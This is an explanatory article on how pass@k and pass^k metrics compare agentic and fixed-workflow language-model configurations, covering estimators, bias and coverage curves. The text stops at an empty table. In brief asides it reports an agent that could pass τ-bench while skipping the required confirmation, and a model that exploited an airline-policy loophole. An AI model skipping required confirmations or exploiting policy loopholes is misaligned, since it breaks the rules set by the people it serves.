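# Single-success and consistency metrics in comparisons of agentic and bounded AI configurations

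## Running one model as an agent or as a fixed workflow, and scoring repeated attempts

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more text. It cannot issue a refund or change a booking without other software that gives it instructions, runs the tools it requests (such as a database lookup or a payment) and returns the results to it. Developers can let the model choose each step, which makes the system an agent, or program the steps into the software in advance and call the model only at certain points, which makes it a workflow. Both systems may use the same model.

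A language model's behavior usually varies between attempts at the same problem, so one attempt is weak evidence of whether an agent or a fixed workflow works better. Researchers therefore run each problem several times and score the attempts together. The pass@k metric credits a system with a problem if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k (read "pass hat k") gives credit only if all k succeed. The two metrics can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

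### One refund, handled two ways

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a set of customer-service problems in a simulated shop. In one, a language model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the correct outcome is that she returns the bottle, gets a refund to her credit card, and learns both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in the conversation.

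Yao and colleagues gave a model this job, along with the policy and fifteen tools, seven of which change the shop's records. At every turn, the model decided whether to write to the customer or call a tool, which tool to call, and with what inputs, up to a limit of 30 actions. This configuration is agentic because the model chooses the next step, which tools to use, when to retry and when to stop.

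A programmer could also build the same service as a bounded configuration, in which program code fixes the order of the steps and the model fills in limited parts. The code asks for an email address and finds the customer. The model reads the customer's request and fills in a form: which order, which items, return or exchange. The code fetches the order, stops unless its status is "delivered", and calculates the saving under each option. The model writes a message explaining the two calculations. The code waits for an explicit yes and then issues the refund. This configuration cannot skip the confirmation because that step is written into the program. But if Davis mentions that another order is going to the wrong address, the form has no field for that, whereas the agent has a tool for changing addresses and may use it.

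Experimenters call each configuration they compare an arm. Here the agentic and bounded arms would use the same model, customer and shop but differ in what controls the steps.

### Autonomy comes in degrees

Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, makes the same distinction between workflows, which follow predefined code paths, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that plans, acts and observes the result in a repeating loop.

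Real systems fall at many points between the extremes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks them by how much the model controls the flow of the program. At the lowest level, the program prints what the model wrote. At the next, the model picks one of two branches that a person coded, such as sending a message to the refunds desk or to technical support. Higher up, it selects a function and its inputs. At the level above that, it decides whether the loop continues, and at the top it writes and runs new code. A rougher test is whether the model decides how many model calls are made. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that some writers reserve the word "autonomous" for systems where it does. The bounded refund service above makes two calls for every customer, while the agent might make six or thirty.

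The customs classifier in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is close to a fixed workflow. It assigns a tariff code to a product in six stages. The early stages extract the product's attributes and retrieve about forty candidate headings, and the later ones cut these to ten and then three before choosing the final code. The model can demote a candidate within a stage but cannot change the order of the stages. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a looser design for open-ended jobs, in which the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model decides what to do at each step.

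In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), working at the bank BMO, ran each model first as a single agent holding the entire policy, then inside a graph of small tasks, with program code moving the case from one task to the next. The graph has five tasks and one decision point for retail requests like Davis's, and 26 tasks and nine decision points for disputed card payments. On two of their five workflows, they also tried a hybrid that kept the small tasks but let the model jump to any of them. The hybrid is neither fully agentic nor fully bounded, so comparing it with the code-controlled graph measures a narrower difference than comparing the graph with the single agent. Readers of reports on "agents versus workflows" need to check which of these comparisons was made.

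### Passing on Monday, failing on Tuesday

A task is one problem with its own pass or fail check, such as the Davis request. A trial is one complete attempt by one arm at one task, started afresh with the shop's records restored. The result normally depends on what the system did, not what it said it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that tells the customer the flight is booked, when the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. In τ-bench, a trial passes if the final database matches the single correct one and the agent's messages contain the required figures.

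Such checks are quick and objective, but they can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by issuing the return without asking for confirmation and still pass. Anthropic reports that on a successor to this benchmark, its model Opus 4.5 failed a task after finding a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result. A success rate measures how often an agent passes the check, so errors in the check carry over into the rate.

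An early mistake can decide the outcome of a whole trial. Suppose the agentic arm handles the Davis request correctly on Monday. On Tuesday, with nothing changed, it may process the exchange first and then be unable to process the return. Yao and colleagues recorded a similar failure, in which a customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from one order. The agent exchanged one item immediately, and the once-per-order rule then prevented it from exchanging the other.

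An agent's next move varies between trials because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and, in ordinary use, draws one of them at random. A different word early on can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information, so the trials diverge further. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran identical coding agents ten times each and found that trials often diverged within the first few percent of the text. This still happened when the model was set to always choose its most likely word. Anthropic found that the test environment also matters, including the computing resources available.

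A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests models on office work in commercial web software and gives partial credit. On one expense-reimbursement task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A second model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs, so its results were consistent but poor.

Bounded arms can also vary between attempts, because the model still reads the customer's request and writes the reply, and it can misread a request it previously read correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed stages reduce variance because the same input always passes through the same stages in the same order. This is plausible, but they present it as a property of the design and don't measure it. Fixing the sequence removes one source of variation, but the model's output at each stage can still vary.

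### The per-task success probability

An arm that sometimes passes a task has some probability, p, of passing it in one trial. Each arm has a separate p for each task, even when two arms are built on the same model.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how widely p can vary even among short exercises. The paper tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on writing small functions. Its chance of success in one try was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for decoding a string whose letters had been shuffled in groups of three. Averaging the three values would not give an accurate p for any of these tasks.

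Experimenters observe passes and fails, not p itself. They can record these results in a table with a row for each combination of task and arm and a column for each trial. The entries below are invented.

| Task | Arm | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return one item | Agentic | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 |
| | Bounded | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 |
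| Exchange two items in one order | Agentic | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 |
| | Bounded | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 |
| Return or exchange, whichever saves more | Agentic | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | 3 |
| | Bounded | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 |
| Correct the address on every open order | Agentic | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| | Bounded | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

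Both arms pass 12 of 20 trials. The agentic arm passes more tasks at least once (four, against three), but the bounded arm passes more tasks every time (two, against one). If the bounded arm's program has no step for addresses, its p in the bottom row is known to be zero without running any trials, and more attempts will not help.

The example uses numbers chosen to produce that reversal. An agent that noticed and corrected its own mistakes would pass consistently and score higher on both metrics, and a well-designed fixed workflow could also beat the agent on both.

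Published results show that one model can beat another on single success and lose to it on consistency. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), four models made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks involving a simulated colleague. Grok 4.7 passed 22 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while GPT-6.1 Sol passed only 14 at least once but five all eight times. Because *Bank-World* compares different models, it does not show whether the same reversal occurs when one model is run as an agent and as a fixed workflow.

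### Where the two measures came from

Pass@k grew out of research on getting computers to write programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated line-by-line descriptions of programs into code. Their system generated candidate programs, then compiled and ran them on sample test cases until one passed or the budget ran out. The selected program also had to pass hidden tests. Trying only the most likely translation solved about a quarter of the problems, while a budget of 100 tries solved 44.7%. They called this measure the "success rate at B", where B is the budget. The candidates came from an ordered search that avoided repeats, so they were not fresh trials in the sense used above.

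Chen and colleagues credited the idea to them, called it pass@k, and applied it to independent samples from Codex. On 164 hand-written problems, a single sample was correct for 28.8%, and at least one of 100 samples was correct for 70.2%. Counting the best of 100 made sense because each problem came with unit tests, small programs that check whether code does what it should, so someone with the tests could run all 100 samples and keep one that worked. Without the tests, much of the gain disappears. For a further-trained version of the model, at least one of 100 samples was correct on 77.5% of the problems, but when they picked the sample in which the model had most confidence, it was correct on only 44.5%.

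A customer-service agent cannot make many attempts and keep the best one, because every customer needs a correct result. For such jobs, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, alongside τ-bench. The leading agent of 2024, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since, but a gap remains. On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in live software products, the best model, Kimi-K3, scored 87.62% when one success in three attempts was enough and 58.82% when all three had to succeed.

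### The question

Many developers believe that autonomy raises the best result a model can reach but makes its results less repeatable. Anthropic advises that workflows offer predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks, while agents suit work that needs flexibility. This advice comes from practice with customers, and it may well be right. An agent can try a different approach on each attempt, so one failure doesn't mean the next attempt will fail, whereas a workflow repeats the same steps. But it is just as easy to imagine a workflow that prevents so many errors that it does better on every measure, or one with steps so badly chosen that it does worse on all of them.

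The question is whether giving the same model control of the steps makes it more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts but less likely to succeed in all of them. Answering it requires running both arms on the same tasks, with enough tasks and enough trials of each to rule out luck. In the invented table, a single failure by the bounded arm on the two-item exchange would have eliminated its lead in consistency.

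## Pass@k and pass^k: definitions, estimators and common errors

Both measures start from the per-task success probability p. If an arm makes k attempts at a task and no attempt affects another, the chance that all of them pass is p multiplied by itself k times. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and in every other case at least one passes. For one task, then:

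pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An arm with p = 0.7 has a pass^3 of 0.343 and a pass@3 of 0.973. Both measures equal p when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k approaches 1 and pass^k approaches 0, unless p is 0 or 1. Pass@k can rise slowly. Codex has a 0.005 chance of decoding a shuffled string, so 100 attempts would produce at least one success only 39% of the time.

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks, which is how Yao and colleagues defined pass^k. The score therefore describes k attempts at the same task and does not directly measure success on k different tasks in a row.

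The p in both formulas depends on the complete configuration, including settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. In τ-bench, p also depends on the language model that plays the customer, because its messages vary between trials too.

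### Estimating both from a limited number of trials

Nobody observes p. An experimenter runs n trials of a task, counts c passes, and estimates the two measures from those counts. The standard estimates, for k no larger than n, are:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. Both formulas count the qualifying groups among all possible groups of k trials from the n that the experimenter ran.

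In the invented refund table, the agentic arm passed trials 2, 3 and 5 of the two-item exchange and failed trials 1 and 4. These five trials form ten pairs. Both trials passed in three pairs (2 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 5), so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. At least one trial passed in nine pairs, all except 1 and 4, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9.

These estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. Before the experiment starts, any given group of k trials has probability p^k of all passing, so the fraction of groups in which every trial passes has expected value p^k, even though the groups overlap. The same argument works for pass@k with failures in place of passes, and Chen and colleagues also prove that result algebraically.

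One set of n trials is enough to estimate both metrics for every k up to n. Suppose an arm passes eight trials out of ten. There are 120 possible groups of three trials. Every group contains at least one pass, because only two trials failed, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1. All three trials passed in 56 of the groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.467. There are 45 possible groups of eight, and only one consists entirely of passes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 0.022.

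Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) work through the same case in *AgentWorld*, a testing framework from PayPal, and conclude that an agent with eight successes in ten trials has only a 2.2% chance of giving eight users in a row a good experience. But the most natural estimate of p from the same ten trials is 0.8, and 0.8^8 is 0.168, more than seven times as high.

### Why the shortcut is biased and the standard estimate is noisy

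The second figure is the plug-in estimate, which substitutes the observed pass rate c/n for p in the formula. The standard estimate draws trials without replacement and multiplies the probabilities of drawing a pass each time. The first draw is a pass with probability 8/10. If a pass is drawn, seven passes remain among nine trials, so the next probability is 7/9, then 6/8, and so on. The plug-in estimate draws with replacement, so the probability stays at 8/10 but the same successful trial can count several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that reusing an observed run is no substitute for a fresh one.

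Suppose p really is 0.8, so that the true pass^8 is 0.168, and many teams each run ten trials.

| Passes in 10 trials | Share of teams | Standard estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 27% | 0.200 | 0.430 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| 7 | 20% | 0 | 0.058 |
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 0 | 0.017 or less |
| Average over teams | | 0.168 | 0.287 |

The plug-in estimate averages 0.287, about 70% too high, because the curve p^k bends upward. An observed rate of 0.9 gives an estimate 0.26 above the true value, while an observed rate of 0.7 gives one only 0.11 below it, so the overestimates and underestimates don't cancel.

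For pass@k, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate consistently understates the true value, and that some gap remains even when n is more than five times k. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm the bias. A laboratory that runs more trials would therefore report a higher pass@k for the same model.

Together, the two biases narrow the gap between pass@k and pass^k, which makes an arm look more consistent than it is. They vanish when p is 0 or 1 and are substantial in between, so in a comparison of an erratic agent with a steady workflow, the shortcut would inflate the agent's pass^k and leave the workflow's almost unchanged.

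The table also shows a weakness of the standard estimate. It is right on average, but no single team gets 0.168. About 62% of teams get 0.022 or less, and 11% get 1. Agarwal and colleagues' 2.2% is therefore calculated correctly but is a poor forecast for one agent. When k is close to n, there are few groups of k trials to average over, and those groups share most of their trials. Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment has a milder case of this problem. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times per task and type of customer, and it passed the refund eligibility task 14 or 15 times. The estimate of pass^8 is 0.23 for 14 passes and 0.50 for 15, so one more pass more than doubles it.

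When k = n, the only group contains all n samples, so the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1. Kulal and colleagues measured success this way when they checked whether any of their candidate programs worked. Drawing exactly k samples gives a high-variance estimate of pass@k, but Chen and colleagues list the method among the unbiased ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, correctly warns of the high variance but wrongly calls the estimate biased.

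Using k = n can be reasonable when there are many tasks, since much of the noise averages out. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each of the 300 agent tasks in the *Claw-Eval* benchmark three times and reported pass@3 and pass^3. More trials per task still help. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100. If an arm passes 80 of 100 trials, the standard estimate of pass^8 is 0.156 and the plug-in estimate is 0.168, so the choice between them hardly matters.

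### Pooling the tasks first

Another mistake is to average the pass rate over all tasks and then apply the formula once. Consider two tasks, one with p = 1 and the other with p = 0. The first always passes three times in a row and the second never does, so pass^3 is 0.5. The average pass rate is also 0.5, but applying the formula to it gives 0.5^3 = 0.125. The same error turns a pass@3 of 0.5 into 0.875. More trials will not fix this, because the error comes from averaging before applying the formula. Milletarì and Kundu's rule is to compute the measure for each task and then average.

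Apart from sampling noise, pooling understates pass^k and overstates pass@k unless every task has the same p, in which case it is exact. Its worst effect in a comparison is that it can hide a difference in consistency between the arms. In the invented refund table, each arm passed 12 of 20 trials, so pooling gives both a pass^2 of 0.36. Estimating pass^2 for each task and then averaging gives 0.40 for the agentic arm and 0.525 for the bounded one.

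Rupawalla's banking benchmark has real data of this kind. On the tasks with a simulated colleague (the multi-turn tasks), Gemini and Grok both passed 36.5% of attempts:

| | Gemini | Grok | Pooled formula, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 36.5% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| pass^4 | 10.2% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| pass@8 | 76% | 88% | 97% |

Gemini's successes were concentrated in fewer tasks, so it more often succeeded repeatedly on the same task. The pooled formula does not account for how successes are distributed across tasks, so it gives the two models the same score on every metric.

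Published figures sometimes appear to come from pooling. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites "empirical testing" in which an agent scores 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. The one-task formulas give the same values for p = 0.7. A real set of tasks could produce this pair by coincidence, but because tasks usually differ in difficulty, the figures are more likely to have been calculated from a single 70% success rate than measured.

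The pooled figure, 0.125, is the chance that three customers all get what they need when each brings a request drawn at random from the two tasks above. Pass^3 is instead the chance that three customers with the *same* request all succeed, averaged over the requests. The pooled figure may be more relevant to a company that wants to know how often it will get through a mixed day without a failure, but it is not pass^k and depends only on the average pass rate.

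### Counting unit tests as attempts

In the estimators, n is the number of complete, separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong when programming benchmark software instead sets n to the number of unit tests that check one submission. If an agent submits one program and it passes four of ten tests, the formula with n = 10 and c = 4 gives a "pass@5" of 0.976. Another agent's program passes two of five tests and scores 1.000. Both agents made one attempt and failed, since a program has to pass all its tests. The second scores higher only because its task had fewer tests.

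The results of unit tests on one program are not independent draws, because the tests all run the same code. One bug can cause many failures at once, and an unchanged program can pass every test of existing behavior.

Jiang and colleagues measured the size of the error on simulated data, in which three artificial agents each attempted ten tasks eight times. The misapplied formula gave the agents scores between 0.96 and 0.98, and the correct one gave scores between 0.00 and 0.125. The order of the agents did not change. The exact gap reflects the design of the simulation, which counted an attempt as successful only if it passed at least 95% of its tests. They write that current benchmarks misapply the formula, but they examine only their own implementation, CodeBench, so they do not show how common the error is.

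They also ran a small trial on real software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made one attempt at each of five repairs to an astronomy library. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one of the five tasks. One patch passed all 644 tests of existing behavior but failed both tests of the behavior it was meant to add.

Despite its name, the replacement measure "reliability@k" is ordinary pass@k, computed from separate attempts. It treats a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts succeeds, so it does not measure whether the agent succeeds every time.

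### Treating a perfect record as certainty

An arm that passes every trial gets an estimate of 1 for pass^k at every k, and an arm that fails every trial gets 0 for pass@k. Neither result determines p, the arm's true probability of passing a trial. An arm with p = 0.8 passes five trials in a row about a third of the time. Codex, which has a 0.17 probability of solving one of the easier list exercises, would fail five in a row 39% of the time, and a table of results would then show it as incapable of solving the exercise.

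The usual formula for the standard error makes this worse. Milletarì and Kundu note that it gives exactly zero when the observed rate is 0 or 1. A chart would then show no error bar on the tasks where a few more trials might have changed the result.

A lower bound on p is more informative. If an arm passes all n trials, values of p below the n-th root of 0.05 are hard to reconcile with the result, because they would produce it less than 5% of the time. For ten passes in ten trials, the bound is 0.74, and an arm with p = 0.74 has a pass^8 of only 0.09. Agarwal and colleagues describe two of their tasks as perfectly reliable after 16 passes in 16 runs, but the same calculation gives lower bounds of 0.83 for p and 0.22 for pass^8. They are more careful elsewhere, reporting an interval from 0.14 to 0.69 for another quantity based on three successes in eight runs.

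Zero is certain only when something other than the trials makes it so, such as the missing address step in the bounded refund service.

### Trials that share memory, caches or conditions

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are independent and have the same p, a condition that is easy to violate without noticing. Rupawalla states that the share of all-pass groups can estimate the chance that k new attempts all succeed only if attempts are independent and identically distributed for a given task and a fixed setup.

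Leftover state is the most obvious way for one trial to affect another. If the shop's database keeps the exchange from trial 1, the once-per-order rule makes trial 2 impossible. Memory usually helps later trials instead, since an agent that keeps notes on a failed attempt may do better on the next one. That could be useful in a product, but the later trials then have a different p from the first. A cache, which returns a stored answer when the same input comes again, can turn ten trials into one trial copied ten times, making the arm look perfectly consistent. This probably affects bounded arms more than agents, because bounded arms tend to send the same prompts in every trial.

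Shared conditions are harder to remove. Anthropic's engineers have noticed, without formally measuring it, that pass rates on agent tests vary with the time of day, probably because the model service slows under heavy traffic. They also list the computing cluster's health, the number of tests running at once and network bandwidth as possible influences.

Shared conditions raise pass^k and lower pass@k for the same reason that mixing easy and hard tasks does. If an arm always passes a task on quiet days and passes it 60% of the time on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common, its overall p is 0.8. Eight trials all pass with probability 0.168 if the day is chosen separately for each trial, but with probability 0.508 if they all run on the same day, because half of all days are quiet and every trial passes on a quiet day. An experimenter who ran each task's trials in one batch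 would therefore report, on average, about three times the pass^8 of one who spread them out.

Starting every trial from a clean copy keeps state and memory from carrying over between trials. Ye and colleagues create a fresh container (an isolated software environment) for every run and reset the logs of the simulated services. Time-of-day effects need a different remedy, such as spreading the trials out.

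### Where a graded score becomes a pass

So far every trial has either passed or failed, but many benchmarks give a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a pass. Pass@k then depends on the best of the k attempts and pass^k on the worst. Suppose one arm scores 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79 on a task and another scores 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.75, only the first arm passes every time. With a threshold of 0.80, the first arm never passes, while the second still passes twice.

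Claw-Eval sets the passing score for an attempt at 0.75. Ye and colleagues recomputed their pass^3 ranking of models at six other thresholds and compared each ranking with the original using the Kendall correlation. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Pass threshold | Kendall correlation with the pass^3 ranking at 0.75 |
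|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 |

The ranking is fairly described as stable near the chosen threshold. But fourteen models form 91 pairs, so if there are no ties, a correlation of 0.89 means that about five pairs changed places when the threshold moved by 0.05. With the threshold at 0.90, about twelve did. These changes matter little for the broad order of the models, but they could determine which of two similar arms appears more consistent.

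The scoring formula also affects which attempts pass. Claw-Eval adds 0.8 times a completion score to 0.2 times a score for recovering from technical faults, and sets the total to zero if the agent breaks a safety rule. Its main experiments injected no faults, so the recovery score was automatically 1. An agent that broke no rule therefore started with 0.2 and needed a completion score of only about 0.69 to reach the 0.75 threshold. With equal weights, it would need 0.50. When Ye and colleagues varied the weight on completion from 0.5 to 1, the ranking by average score barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.93 with the original ranking. For the pass^3 ranking, the correlation fell to 0.78 at equal weights, because the new weights moved borderline attempts across the threshold.

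Rupawalla counts an attempt as a pass only if it earns full marks, which favors Sol over Gemini. Of its 200 multi-turn attempts, Sol completed 85 in full and earned partial credit on 3. Gemini completed 73 and earned partial credit on 31. If any credit counted as a pass, Gemini would lead by 104 to 88.

The same sensitivity to the threshold could distort a comparison of an agent with a workflow. A workflow that does the same 74% of a job every time has a pass^k of 0 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1 at a threshold of 0.73. The pass^k of an agent whose scores are spread widely would barely change. One safeguard is to report results at several thresholds. Another is to report the average best score in k attempts, which needs no threshold and which *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows is equal to pass@k averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, the average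 worst score in k attempts is equal to pass^k averaged over those thresholds.

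## When pass@k and pass^k rank two configurations differently

On a single task, pass@k and pass^k always rank two arms the same way, because both rise with the per-attempt success rate p. The same holds for a whole benchmark if one arm has the higher p on every task. The measures can disagree only if each arm has the higher p on some tasks, and whether they do depends on how each arm's success is spread over the tasks.

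Suppose the agentic arm passes each task with probability 0.7. The bounded arm always passes the 65% of tasks its program covers and never passes the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic: p = 0.7 on every task | 0.70 | 0.973 | 0.343 |
| Bounded: p = 1 on 65% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The agentic arm is slightly ahead on one attempt and far ahead on pass@3, which requires only one success in three attempts, but the bounded arm succeeds on all three attempts (pass^3) for nearly twice as many tasks. Extra attempts help the agentic arm because its failures happen by chance, but they don't help the bounded arm because its second and third attempts always repeat the first result.

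The two metrics can rank the arms differently even when the bounded arm's pass@1 is far below the agent's. With k = 3, any all-or-nothing arm that passes between 34.3% and 97.3% of the tasks scores lower than this agent on pass@3 and higher on pass^3. A workflow that handled only 35% of the tasks, half the agent's pass@1, would fall in that range. With k = 8, the agent's pass^8 is 0.058, so a workflow that handled 6% of the tasks would be enough for the rankings to differ. A lead in pass^k at a large k is therefore weak evidence that an arm gets more work done.

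A workflow can also have the higher pass@3 while an agent has the higher pass^3. This happens if the workflow has one unreliable model call that fails 30% of the time whatever the task, and the agent always succeeds on 65% of the tasks but lacks a tool the others need.

Real arms are less extreme. Suppose the agent passes half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, while the bounded arm passes 68% of the tasks with probability 0.95 and never passes the rest. The agent still leads on pass@3, by 0.937 to 0.680, and the bounded arm still leads on pass^3, by 0.583 to 0.427. But if the agent's success is more uneven, with a probability of 0.95 on two thirds of the tasks and 0.2 on the rest, its pass@1 is still 0.70 and its pass^3 rises to 0.574, close to the bounded arm's 0.583.

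### Why spreading success evenly helps one measure and hurts the other

With k = 2, the effect has an exact formula. Write V for the between-task variance, the variance of p from one task to another. Then:

pass^2 = (pass@1)^2 + V

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − pass@1)^2 − V

If two arms have the same pass@1, the one with the larger V scores higher on pass^2 and lower on pass@2 by the same amount. In the invented refund table, the arms tie on pass@1, and the bounded arm scores 0.125 higher on pass^2 and 0.125 lower on pass@2 (0.675 to 0.80).

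For larger k, the two metrics can rank configurations differently because their curves bend in opposite directions. The graph of p^k bends upward (it is convex), so raising p on one task and lowering it by the same amount on an equally hard task increases the average pass^k. The graph of 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward (it is concave), so the same change decreases the average pass@k. Two tasks with p = 0.5 have an average pass^3 of 0.125 and an average pass@3 of 0.875. If p is 0.3 on one task and 0.7 on the other, the averages are 0.185 and 0.815. If p is 0 on one and 1 on the other, both averages are 0.5.

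These two extremes set the limits for any arm. An arm with a pass@1 of 0.7 must have a pass^3 between 0.343 and 0.7 and a pass@3 between 0.7 and 0.973. Its pass^3 is lowest and its pass@3 highest when it succeeds at the same rate on every task, and both equal 0.7 when it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

### The coverage curve

Average and variance are not always enough to predict the ranking when k is above 2. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) use a fuller description in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, a different paper from the one by Jiang and colleagues with the same main title. For every threshold t from 0 to 1, they record the share of tasks on which p is at least t, which they call Cover@τ. Plotted against t, this share forms a coverage curve, G(t), which never rises as t increases.

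In the opening example, the agentic arm's curve stays at 1 up to t = 0.7 and then drops to zero. The bounded arm's curve is 0.65 for every threshold above zero, so the curves cross at t = 0.7.

Both measures are weighted averages of this curve. For one task, the slope of p^k at the point t is k·t^(k−1), and adding up the slopes from 0 to p gives p^k. A task therefore earns the weight k·t^(k−1) at every threshold it reaches, and nothing above that. Averaging over tasks puts the share of tasks that reach each threshold, G(t), in place of the single task's yes or no. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − t)^(k−1), and the same steps apply. With both integrals running from t = 0 to t = 1:

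pass@k = ∫ k(1 − t)^(k−1) G(t) dt

pass^k = ∫ k·t^(k−1) G(t) dt

Dragoi and colleagues prove the result for pass@k, and the one for pass^k is its mirror image. When k = 1, both weights equal 1 at every threshold, so pass@1 is the unweighted area under the curve. As k grows, the weight shifts toward low thresholds in pass@k and toward high thresholds in pass^k. At k = 3, thresholds below 0.5 carry 87.5% of the weight in pass@3 and 12.5% in pass^3. At k = 20, about 88% of the weight lies below t = 0.1 in pass@20 and above t = 0.9 in pass^20.

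If one arm's curve is never below the other's, that arm is at least as good on both measures at every k, so a reversal requires the curves to cross. This condition is more exact than the one about individual tasks, because two arms can each do better on different tasks and still have identical curves. For example, an arm with p = 0.2 and 0.8 on two tasks ties with an arm with p = 0.8 and 0.2 on both measures at every k.

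Even when two arms' curves cross, pass@k and pass^k may rank the arms the same way. If the bounded arm in the opening example instead always passed 30% of the tasks, the curves would still cross at 0.7, but the agent would lead on both pass@3 (0.973 to 0.30) and pass^3 (0.343 to 0.30). The rankings would differ at k = 4, where the agent's pass^4 is 0.240, below the bounded arm's 0.30. For other pairs of arms, the rankings agree at every k. For example, an arm with p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three tasks always beats an arm with p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 on both measures, although the second arm's curve is higher for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6. However, if two arms have the same pass@1 and their curves cross exactly once, the measures disagree at every k from 2 upward.

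*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats pass@k and pass^k as the extremes of one family, G-Pass@k, which requires at least a chosen fraction of the k attempts to pass. Requiring two passes out of three puts the most weight on thresholds near 0.5. Under that requirement, the agent in the opening example scores 0.784 and the bounded arm 0.65, so the bounded arm's advantage depends on requiring every attempt to pass.

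Dragoi and colleagues developed their curve because they distrust pass@k at large k. One of their test sets consists of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. A base model without extra training on such problems solved every problem at least once when given 8,192 attempts at each. Picking one of the 30 answers at random would succeed within 100 attempts 97% of the time, so a perfect score need not reflect any skill at probability. On a harder version of the set, the base model was far ahead of its trained versions at large k, but its coverage fell sharply once the threshold reached 0.025. The objection is weaker for agents that must leave a database in one exact state, because blind guessing rarely does that. It still applies to agents that choose among a few options, such as approving or refusing a refund.

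In these terms, the common belief about autonomy is that an agent's coverage curve starts higher than a workflow's and ends lower. This belief is wrong if either curve is higher throughout.

### Reversals among models on Thinkingbox

Rankings do reverse in real data, but the cases below do not show that autonomy causes a reversal. Like Rupawalla's banking results, they compare different models or different training, and the model chooses its own steps in every configuration.

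The largest reversals come from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built Thinkingbox, a simulated environment for business tasks such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or granting an employee access to software. Eighteen models attempted 507 tasks 20 times each. An attempt passed only if the final database matched the expected one, with nothing missing and nothing extra, and 30 of the tasks also had a check on the final message. These are the six models with the highest pass@1, leaving out the ones that Li and colleagues trained themselves:

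| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
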